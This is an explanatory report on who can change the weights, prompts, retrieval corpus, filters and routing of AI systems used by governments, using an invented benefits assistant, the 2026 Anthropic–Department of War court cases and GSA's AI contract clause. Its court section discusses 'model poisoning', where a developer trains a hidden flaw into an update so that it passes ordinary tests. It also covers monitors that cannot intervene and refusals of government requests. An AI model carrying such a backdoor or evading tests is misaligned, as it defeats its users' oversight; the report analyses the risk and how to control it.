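# Who controls changes to the AI models and prompts that governments use

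## What can be changed in a government AI system, and who can change it

Governments use large language models, programs that generate text from patterns learned in training, to answer questions from the public, summarise documents and help staff apply rules. Few public bodies train their own models. More often, one company trains the model, another runs the computers, a contractor writes the software around it, and the agency supplies instructions and documents. Any of these parties may be able to change the system's answers after the agency has tested and approved the system. Change control is the engineering term for the rules on who may make a change, who must approve it and what record must be kept.

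Applying those rules requires a list of what can be changed. An AI system's configuration is everything that shapes an answer apart from the user's question. It includes the weights, the system prompt, the retrieval corpus, filters, tools, routing and settings. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model and determine how it responds. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question, and users usually can't see it. The retrieval corpus is the set of documents that the system searches and passes to the model when it answers. An agency that has approved "the model" has approved only the weights, not the rest of the configuration.

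### One question, step by step

In this invented example, a state benefits agency has an assistant on its website that answers questions about eligibility. An integrator (a contractor that builds a government system around another company's model) wrote the software. The model runs in a government cloud that a third company operates. Inside the agency, a platform team manages accounts and access, and a programme office is responsible for the food-assistance rules.

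A real government AI project can involve a state, an AI company and an integrator. In June 2025, Maryland launched a bilingual chatbot for its summer food benefit, using a model from the AI company Anthropic. The Office of the Governor of Maryland lists the chatbot among the state's collaborations with Anthropic and the integrator Percepta. Anthropic has since described another assistant that will help residents apply for food assistance, Medicaid and cash assistance.

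A resident types, "I started a part-time job last week. Do I still get food assistance?" Before any model receives the question, the software runs it through an input filter. *GOV.UK Chat*, an October 2025 technical record from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry, describes a real example, the British government's chatbot of the same name. Its first filter rejects any question that contains a pattern such as a phone number, email address or card number. If the invented agency's case numbers had sixteen digits, like a card number, a filter like that would turn away people who quoted them. An edit to a filter takes effect as soon as the new software is live, and the code history should show it. Somebody can count the extra questions that a stricter filter rejects, but a looser filter leaves no such record of the extra questions it lets through.

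Routing, the step that decides how the system handles each message, can also be changed. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) describes a language model that sorts each message and picks a response strategy from a fixed set, which covers greetings, requests for advice and questions that published guidance can answer. The resident's message could be classed as either an eligibility question or a request for personal advice. If the benefits assistant answers requests for advice with a phone number, somebody who rewords the description of that category can send thousands of residents to the phone line without making any answer wrong. Routing can also choose between models. In 2025 OpenAI tested a router in ChatGPT that sent individual messages on emotional subjects to a stricter model, and The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch. Because the answers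 don't show that routing has changed, the log needs to record the route each message took.

The system then searches the retrieval corpus for pages on income limits and on reporting a new job. The corpus is probably the part of the system that changes most often. GOV.UK Chat searches roughly 100,000 pages, cut into about 700,000 passages, and the government's publishing software sends a page to the search index each time staff publish or update it. A civil servant who corrects a page can therefore change the chatbot's answers, perhaps without knowing that the chatbot exists. The Government Digital Service also ranks search results using weights for different document types, so a change to the ranking could place an old rule above the current one even if no document changed. The page's publication history records edits to the page, and the code history records edits to the ranking. To reconstruct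 what the resident got, an investigator would also need the passages that the search returned at the time.

Next the software puts the system prompt in front of the question, and this text can have several authors. Anthropic writes one for its own web and mobile apps, but it does not apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core text for its apps and does not publish the versions used in chats with web search turned on. The integrator writes instructions about format and citations, and the agency adds its own about tone and what to decline.

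A platform between the agency and the vendor can add another layer of instructions. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, runs a service called USAi that gives federal agencies access to several companies' models. The built-in prompt of its chat product, which USAi's *API Documentation* quotes in part, tells the model that it is not an expert in government policies or law and should give general guidance only. Without that line, the benefits assistant might give the resident a figure, but with it the assistant would probably suggest that she call a caseworker. A prompt edit takes effect with the next question, and if it is made in a text box on an administration page, the old wording may not be saved.

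A developer changes a model's weights by training a new version, and someone then switches the system to that version. Training takes a long time, but the switch takes one line of configuration and leaves a new version name as its trace. In GOV.UK Chat, a language model classifies the questions, writes the answers and helps to check them, so a new version can change how all of those jobs are done at once. A fine-tune is further training that alters a model's weights for a particular purpose or customer. The invented integrator might fine-tune the model on old agency letters to get the house style, and could bring in outdated rules as well. That would leave a new model file and maybe a record of the training data. DSIT states that GOV.UK does no training of its own.

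Settings control how long an answer may be, how much the wording varies, and how much the model reasons before it replies. Tools are programs that the model can call. The benefits assistant has an income calculator, and if the calculator used an out-of-date threshold, the resident would get a wrong figure even if the weights and the prompt hadn't changed. Changes to the threshold are recorded in the calculator's own database, which the people who run the assistant may never look at.

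A last filter checks the draft answer. For models from OpenAI and xAI, USAi leaves on a Microsoft filter that covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, among other things. For models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, it adds nothing to the developers' own safeguards. A team that changes vendors through USAi can therefore change filters without meaning to. For example, a resident who mentions that she has left a violent partner might be blocked with one model but not with another.

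How much harm a small edit can do shows best in a case where the weights stayed the same. In the spring of 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Kind of part | Live from | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons before replying | Setting | 4 March | 7 April |
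| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning from sessions that had once sat idle | Surrounding software | 26 March | 10 April |
| One added instruction limiting the length of replies | System prompt | 16 April | 20 April |

Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the added instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company had begun investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Customers who called the model through the API noticed nothing, since all three changes were in the product around it. That is only mildly reassuring for the benefits agency, because its integrator maintains a similar product layer and presumably has fewer people to test it.

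### Three places to run the model

Who can make these changes depends largely on where the model runs. In a vendor's online service, the developer operates the model weights, request router and safety filters on its own machines, so it can add a check at any time. OpenAI, for instance, applies additional safeguards to some API requests about biology and cybersecurity, depending on the request and the account's recent activity, which may delay the response or block content. A public health agency might trigger these safeguards, though a benefits office probably wouldn't.

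The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did have some prompts refused in 2025, for a related reason. It was using the commercial model of Anthropic's Claude instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the episode in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling of 27 August in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. By the court's account, the refusals happened because the CDC had the commercial model, not because anyone had altered it. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's purposes, and the court found no sign that the CDC had suspected malice or even negligence.

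The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. An official whose question is refused cannot tell from the refusal whether someone has changed the system or the agency bought the wrong version.

In the second arrangement, a third party runs the model in a cloud. On its Bedrock service, Amazon deploys other companies' models in accounts that those companies cannot enter, as AWS states in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. GOV.UK Chat uses Bedrock from an account that GOV.UK holds. The developer loses direct access to the running system, and the cloud operator gains some control over it because it decides which versions to offer and when to withdraw them. GSA manages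 USAi, a government platform built on commercial clouds, and the model vendors have no access to its prompts, responses or uploaded documents.

The third arrangement is a copy of the model inside a closed government network. The fullest public description is in the same court order and relies on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. Once Anthropic has handed over a model for use on the military's systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down the copy, or see what users type. The copy does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model and offer it as a complete replacement. The cloud providers and the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) test the replacement before they approve it for operational use.

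A classified setting does not guarantee that arrangement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes OpenAI's deal with the same department as cloud-only, with safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates. OpenAI presents this as a protection against misuse, and it may well be one, but it also lets OpenAI change part of the configuration after approval. An agency that wants to know whether its vendor can reach the system has to ask who operates each part.

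### What version pinning holds still

Customers usually guard against unwanted replacement by version pinning, which means fixing a system to one named model version until they choose to move. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat lists a Claude Sonnet 4 version whose name contains the date 14 May 2025. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed version and that changed weights will get a new ID. Its newer IDs have no date but are still pinned. For some older models, however, Anthropic also accepts a short alias that points to the latest dated version.

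OpenAI also offers both kinds of name. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, it describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that behaviour stays consistent. The name "chat-latest" points to the newest model available to ChatGPT's paying users, and OpenAI moved it again according to the *Changelog* entry for 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models for production use instead. An integrator that used "chat-latest" in the benefits assistant would let OpenAI choose the date of every later model change.

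Pinning a model version does not fix everything that affects its behaviour. Anthropic warns that the components around the weights, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word, can change while the model ID stays the same, and that these updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's statements about consistency are less cautious, and an agency would do better to plan on Anthropic's account. Pinning the model also does not prevent changes to the prompt, the corpus or the income calculator.

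Pinned model versions are eventually retired, too. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic commits to at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and tells customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. The version in GOV.UK Chat's record was due to be retired from Anthropic's own API on 15 June 2026, thirteen months after the date in its name, according to FlareCanary's *Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 retire June 15* (2026). Amazon's date may have been different, but either way, a public service that lasts ten years will go through many models.

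For standard deployments in its government cloud, Microsoft lets the customer choose how a model version is replaced. The deployment can move whenever Microsoft names a new default version, with at least two weeks' notice. It can move when the current version retires. Or it can stay on the current version, in which case it returns errors from the retirement date until someone updates it. If the integrator never sets this option, Microsoft moves the deployment automatically at retirement. For the benefits agency, errors seem better than an automatic replacement, because staff will notice if the assistant stops working but may not notice if it starts explaining the income rules differently.

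### Who has the technical ability

The table below shows what each party could do to the invented assistant in its government cloud, using the access that party normally has. Real contracts divide the work in other ways.

| Part | Developer | Cloud operator | Integrator | Agency platform team | Programme office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains and retires versions; cannot reach the running copy | Offers and withdraws versions; carries out automatic upgrades | Selects the version | Can block a version or select another | No access |
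| Fine-tune | No access | Stores and runs it | Trains and loads it | Can withhold the encryption key, if it holds it | Supplies example letters |
| System prompt | Only in its own apps | No routine access | Edits all of it | Edits all of it | Edits the agency's wording, if it has a login |
| Retrieval corpus | No access | Runs the storage | Edits search and ranking | Controls who may add documents | Publishes and withdraws pages |
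| Filters | Trains refusals into the weights | Changes the default filters | Adds and tunes the assistant's own | Can switch them on or off | No access |
| Tools | No access | No routine access | Writes the code | Grants or cuts off connections | Supplies the income limits |
| Routing | No access | Decides which machines handle a request | Writes the rules | Can redirect or stop traffic | No access |
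| Settings | Recommends values | Sets defaults and limits | Sets values | Can override values | No access |

In a vendor's online service, the developer does most of what the cloud operator does here. In a closed network, the government or its main contractor holds those powers, and the developer only supplies new versions. The entry about the encryption key is based on AWS's Bedrock service, where a customer can encrypt a fine-tuned model under a key the customer manages, and Bedrock needs permission to use that key. "No routine access" is a weaker assurance than "no access". Whoever runs the machines could in principle alter the files on them, and an agency needs technical proof, such as hashes or hardware attestation, to rule that out.

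As the table shows, the integrator can change every part of the assistant, which no other party can do. The public associates the model with a different company, and a different body is accountable for the benefit decisions.

### Ability, authority and silent changes

Change authority is the legal or contractual right to decide that a change goes live. The people who hold it are often not the people with the technical ability to make the change. For example, the programme office has the authority to say what the income limit is but cannot open the calculator's code. An engineer at the integrator can rewrite the system prompt without having the right to decide what the agency tells residents about the law.

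Owning a system prompt does not by itself give an agency control over who can change it. The March 2026 draft of GSA's contract clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which was later revised, counted system prompts and knowledge bases as government data and fine-tunes as custom development, and gave the government ownership of them all. Under such a clause, the integrator's engineer would still have the password needed to change the agency's prompt.

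An organization that runs a shared AI platform can remove a model for many agencies at once, as GSA's actions on USAi in February 2026 show. On 27 February President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, GSA told agencies the same day that USAi would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. GSA also removed the company from the schedule through which public bodies buy at pre-negotiated prices. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies that used its models made the change on USAi. GSA had the ability to make it, under authority claimed for the President. Other departments had their own controls, and leaders at Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools for all staff.

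After a court paused the directive on 26 March, GSA restored the earlier arrangement, and USAi now lists ten Anthropic models. Any agency that had built an application on one of them through USAi would have had to switch immediately to another developer's model, which would refuse different requests and might have different filters. Once access was restored, the agency would have had to switch back or keep the replacement. Pinning would not have helped, because it fixes which version of a model an application uses but gives the agency no right to keep using it.

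The suspension was abrupt, but it was not a silent change, because GSA told the agencies. A silent change is one to the configuration that the public body using the system was not told about, or that it made itself without a record others can inspect. Outside companies can cause a silent change without hiding anything. For example, Microsoft emails retirement notices to the owners and contributors of a cloud subscription. If the integrator opened the subscription, the notice may reach only the integrator, and the benefits agency's model may change without the agency being told. Each company can still say that it followed its procedure.

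The second half of the definition covers the agency's own staff. For example, a manager in the programme office might open the administration page and add a line telling the model not to discuss appeals. The manager may even have the authority to do this. But a resident who lost her benefit the following week would not be told of her right to challenge the decision, and nobody who looked into it later could find out why. DSIT logs all access to GOV.UK Chat's administration system for audit, but an auditor can't recover the old wording from an access log unless the system also keeps every version of the text.

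## The court fight over a vendor's power to change military AI

In 2026 two American courts examined how much power Anthropic keeps over an AI model that the Department of War already uses. They reached opposite results, partly because they applied different statutes. The government also changed its account of the danger, from a vendor that could switch off a model in the middle of a battle to one that could deliver a bad replacement.

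### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov under a looser policy than the commercial one. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department didn't treat those limits as a security problem at the time. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Department signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

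That autumn the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Department's AI platforms. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Department move to another vendor.

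On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump issued the order that led GSA to remove Anthropic's models from USAi, and Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Department offices then had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

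Until then, the argument was about what the Department could do with Claude, and nobody had accused Anthropic of changing it. A vendor can have a contractual say in how a customer uses a model without being able to alter it. The Department connected the two by arguing that a company with strong views about how its model is used might change the model to enforce them.

### What the Department feared

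The Department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour during a military operation, if it felt the Department had crossed one of its red lines. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and called the model a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

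These fears depend on different kinds of access. Anthropic would need a connection to the running copy of Claude to disable it during an operation. The model would drift in the way Michael described only if somebody kept training it after delivery. A hidden bias could already be in the weights when the model arrives, so it would require no later change.

Michael also gave reasons to think that Anthropic might interfere. He wrote that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. In a later declaration, he traced this to a December 2025 meeting and said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. That arrangement would have given Anthropic a formal veto but no access to the software, though it's easy to see why a military would reject it.

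His other example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

### What Anthropic could reach

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The undisputed evidence was that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is on the military's systems. That evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, but the government was well placed to contradict it. The Department controlled the systems, and Michael had told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government's lawyers did not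 claim that the audit had found any, and offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed copy.

The fear of drift is mistaken for a similar reason. Claude's weights don't change while people use it, and Anthropic can't add data to a copy it can't reach. The answers could still change if someone edited the prompt or the documents given to the model. But on these systems Anthropic only supplied the model to the Department or its main contractor, so someone else had to build and run the rest. As in the benefits example, an integrator, which the Department was not worried about, could probably do more than the developer to change the next day's answers.

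Anthropic also had no technical way to enforce its usage policy, and it could not see how the Department used Claude. If an official had asked Claude Gov to help with mass surveillance, the model might have refused because of its training, but Anthropic would not have learned of the request.

As a further protection, the Department tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. Testers gave the model prompts that imitated its intended uses and compared its behaviour with baselines from other models and with human responses. They and the cloud providers also ran security tests. Anthropic did not run or supervise the evaluations, and only responded to the Department's feedback and requests. The Department therefore had change authority over every replacement model and the technical ability to keep one out.

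OpenAI says it updates the safety filters in its deal with the Department, so it seems to have more access than Anthropic had. It would be strange for the Department to accept that arrangement if its main worry had been a vendor's access to running systems.

### From a shut-off to a poisoned update

The government soon stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Department's "true concern". They described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy judgments into an updated version before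 delivering it.

Judge Lin took the change as a sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She also pointed to an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and to events in April, when the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. She answered the poisoning argument by noting that the Department tested each new model and decided when to install it, so a bad future version was not an emergency. The government, she found, had produced no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw.

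On that last point, the judge found that the government had not supported its claim, but did not find that the tests would work. The poisoning argument could still be right despite the evidence of pretext, because officials can give a sound reason late or for bad motives.

A poisoned update is technically much more plausible than a shut-off. Anthropic trains every version of Claude, and no customer can inspect the weights and list what the model will do. A developer could try to train a model to pass ordinary tests but fail at one narrow task in rare conditions. Testing for such a flaw would be hard. Weeks of Anthropic's internal tests missed the harm done by one instruction added to Claude Code, even though nobody was trying to hide anything.

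The six-month removal period also fits the later argument better. If the Department expected Anthropic to shut Claude off during a battle, it would be odd to leave Claude in place for half a year. The delay makes more sense if the danger was in the next version, because the copies already installed would not change.

The government had no evidence that Anthropic would do such a thing. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Judge Lin added that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. In her view, Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the Department's terms.

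### Why the two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two statutes that define supply-chain risk differently. Congress required challenges under the later one to go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to challenge the same decision in two courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
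| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Possible effect | Surveilling, denying, disrupting or otherwise degrading a national security system | Surveilling, denying, disrupting or otherwise manipulating a product or its information |
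| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacking. Congress had passed it out of concern over counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. A company that openly insists on a contract term does not fit that description.

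She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The Department had also broken its own regulations, which call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who was on the other side of the negotiation from Anthropic, made the assessment instead. Her ruling left the Department free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another vendor.

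Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Anthropic argued that Congress had written section 4713 against hostile states and other bad actors, so "manipulate" should cover only conduct with ill intent. The majority disagreed. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. Under those definitions, it doesn't matter what the vendor's motive is or whether it acts in secret.

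The majority could then rely on what Anthropic does openly. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of principles the company wrote. The D.C. Circuit noted that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. On this reasoning, a refusal that Anthropic trained into the weights before delivery was enough to create the risk, even if the company never touched an installed copy.

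The refusals presumably included those at the CDC, which the government's lawyers had raised repeatedly. Judge Lin had thought that episode showed little more than an agency using the commercial version of Claude. Both courts considered the same behaviour, but one asked whether anyone had sabotaged the model and the other asked whether the developer controlled what it would do.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The D.C. Circuit majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department could not keep using old versions forever. The court had already noted in April, when it declined to suspend the designation during the case, that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk"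 Designation* (2026) quotes the order.

The rulings conflict less on the law than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had no objection to Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, but held that they did not settle a case under section 4713. The rulings disagree more sharply about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Department considered essential, while Judge Lin had found retaliation for speech.

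### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought that the majority had misread "manipulate". In her view, the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception, and so did the history of the law. An honest contractor that openly enforces a limit on its product was not what Congress had in mind. (The case page of the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* has this backwards and reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition.)

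She also objected to the consequences of the majority's reading. Under that reading, as CCIA quotes her, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Her objection is even stronger for AI than for most products, because every developer arranges and controls what its model does by training it. If training a model to decline some requests counts as manipulating it, then every major developer is a potential supply-chain risk, and the Secretary can choose which of them to exclude.

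Section 4713 also requires the head of an agency to determine in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The court weakened these limits by not applying them strictly. It accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break without having to look into each contractor's use of Claude. Katsas and Rao had already questioned at the May hearing whether judges could second-guess him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

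### The best case for each side

The Department's best argument holds even if Anthropic is not a saboteur. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, criticised Judge Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute and had filed his own brief supporting the government in the appeals court. An officer whose software refuses an order has the same problem whether the developer meant to harm the mission or to prevent a misuse. A refusal trained into a model is also less precise than a contract clause. Training a model to avoid mass surveillance of Americans could also make it less willing to help with lawful intelligence work, and neither side might know until someone needed an answer.

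The appeals court was also reluctant to interfere during a war. In its April order, quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the Department gets vital AI technology during an active conflict.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Department could already protect itself. It could test a new version and refuse to install it, or it could stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The government replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not address cases where Anthropic is a subcontractor and Claude is part of another company's product. That is a real problem, because an agency can't refuse a new model if it doesn't know its integrator has adopted one. But Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem, and Judge Lin pointed out that procurement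 rules already cover risky subcontractors. The Department could also have asked its contractors to disclose which models they use and to get approval before replacing them, a far less drastic step than calling the developer a threat to national security.

The California record is a much better guide to who could alter the deployed model, because the government had every opportunity to contradict it and didn't. The appeals court was right that the record doesn't settle who could alter the next version. But the court responded to that problem by approving the exclusion of one vendor for a power that every vendor has.

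On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority was wrong to rely on a dictionary because Congress's wording points to narrower threats.

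The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. For now, only the designation under section 4713 stands, not the one under section 3252.

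### The running copy and its successor

The case shows that controlling a running copy of a model and controlling its next version are separate powers. Whoever operates the machines controls the running copy, which on a closed military network means the Department and its contractors. The developer controls the next version because it decides what to train into the model long before any customer sees it.

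A customer can respond to a successor model only by testing it, delaying it or refusing it. Refusing gets harder over time because the old model falls behind newer ones and the Department has set itself a target for adopting new models quickly. Still, a military that holds its own copy of a model can keep running it for as long as the licence and the hardware allow. The invented benefits agency can't do that because the cloud model it uses has a retirement date.

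In a vendor's online service, the developer holds both powers because it runs the current version and trains the next one. An agency using such a service would be wrong to conclude from the Anthropic case that the developer can't change the deployed model.

Contract terms deal with only part of this. GSA's draft clause proposed that agencies own their prompts and fine-tunes, but that ownership would give them no say in how the developer trains its next general model. An "any lawful use" term stops a vendor from forbidding lawful uses, but the model may still refuse them because of its training.

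In the California case, the government told the court that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the Department's contractual rights. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing on 27 February. The same reasoning applies to a vendor that did sign, since it too will train the next version. The Department will have to test that version to find out what has changed.

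## Writing change control into the contract

The Department of War could test each new Claude model and refuse to install it. Most public bodies don't run the models they use, so they depend on a contract that requires notice of a change and time to examine it. The main American attempt to write such terms is GSA's clause 552.239-7001.

GSA published a draft of the clause on 6 March 2026 and a heavily revised one on 17 June. It announced the final version on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA adopted the clause through a class deviation, a departure from its own purchasing regulations. A deviation works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rule, as Will explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may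 also add the clause to existing contracts.

Most of GSA's clause covers who owns government data and who may see it. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The hypothetical state benefits agency would get these terms only if it bought its assistant through GSA, as states may do for some technology. Otherwise it would have to write its own terms, which could improve on GSA's.

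The table compares the two drafts with the adopted text, as lawyers and reporters have described it. "Contractor" means the prime contractor, the company that signs with the government. In the benefits example, that is the integrator.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Adopted clause, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned change | 30 days, for changes to disclosed AI systems or to service providers | 30 days, for any planned material change affecting services | Summaries do not mention it |
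| Notice of a harmful change | 7 days after identifying it | 7 days after identifying it | 7 days after identifying it |
| Emergency notice | None | At once, or as soon as practicable | Summaries do not mention it |
| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort: 30 days for major versions, 15 for minor | Same periods | Same periods, with a looser rule if an outside company retires the model |
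| Fine-tunes and government prompts | Government owns them | Government owns them | Contractor must delete fine-tuned weights when the contract ends |
| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every service provider | Four clauses for four roles | Terms pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Weights and trade secrets | No exception | Contractor need not disclose them | Summaries do not mention it |
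| Government's own tests | At any time, with undisclosed questions | Same, but government must explain a finding of bias | Right kept; contractor owes best efforts on testing tools |

### Twenty-six days of use

Suppose an update on 1 March weakens the benefits assistant's guardrails. The assistant used to send residents with complicated cases to a caseworker, but now it tells some of them that they qualify. The integrator identifies the problem on 20 March, so it has until 27 March to notify the agency. If it gives notice on 27 March, it meets the deadline, but residents will have used the weakened assistant for 26 days, which is 13,000 conversations at 500 a day.

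GSA had a fair reason to start the reporting deadline when the contractor identifies the harm. A deadline that ran from the change itself would put honest contractors in breach for not reporting faults they hadn't found. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that updates which subtly shift a model's performance are common. Contractors will need monitoring to catch these shifts, but those that check less often will also have less to report.

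The March draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to evaluate the system's answers regularly against verified facts. However, GSA excluded answers given to government users from that evaluation, and a separate term restricted human review of government data. The June draft required technical controls that stop staff from viewing the data at all. These limits protect residents' privacy, but they may also leave the company that must report a change unable to read the conversations that would reveal it.

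A fault could be over before the notice was due. The instruction that made Claude Code worse in April 2026 was live for four days. A contractor that identified and removed a similar fault on the same day could wait another week to report it.

The notice would still help the agency work out which old conversations to check. The March draft required it to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any new limitations. The June draft added the systems affected and any rollback available. A contractor could supply all of this without reversing the change or contacting any residents.

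### Thirty days' warning, and emergencies

The advance notice term was narrow at first. In March, GSA asked for 30 days' notice only if the contractor planned to change what it had disclosed about its AI systems, or to add or materially change a service provider. The June draft covered any planned material change affecting services, including a new model or different data protection controls.

Under the June draft, the integrator would have owed the agency notice by 30 January if it had planned the 1 March update and considered it material. But few companies set out to weaken guardrails, so the integrator would have believed the update was harmless and described it that way in the notice.

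A general 30-day notice does not appear in Will's summary of the adopted clause or in Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a blog post for private buyers. An agency that wants one should check the final text and, if necessary, add the requirement to its own order.

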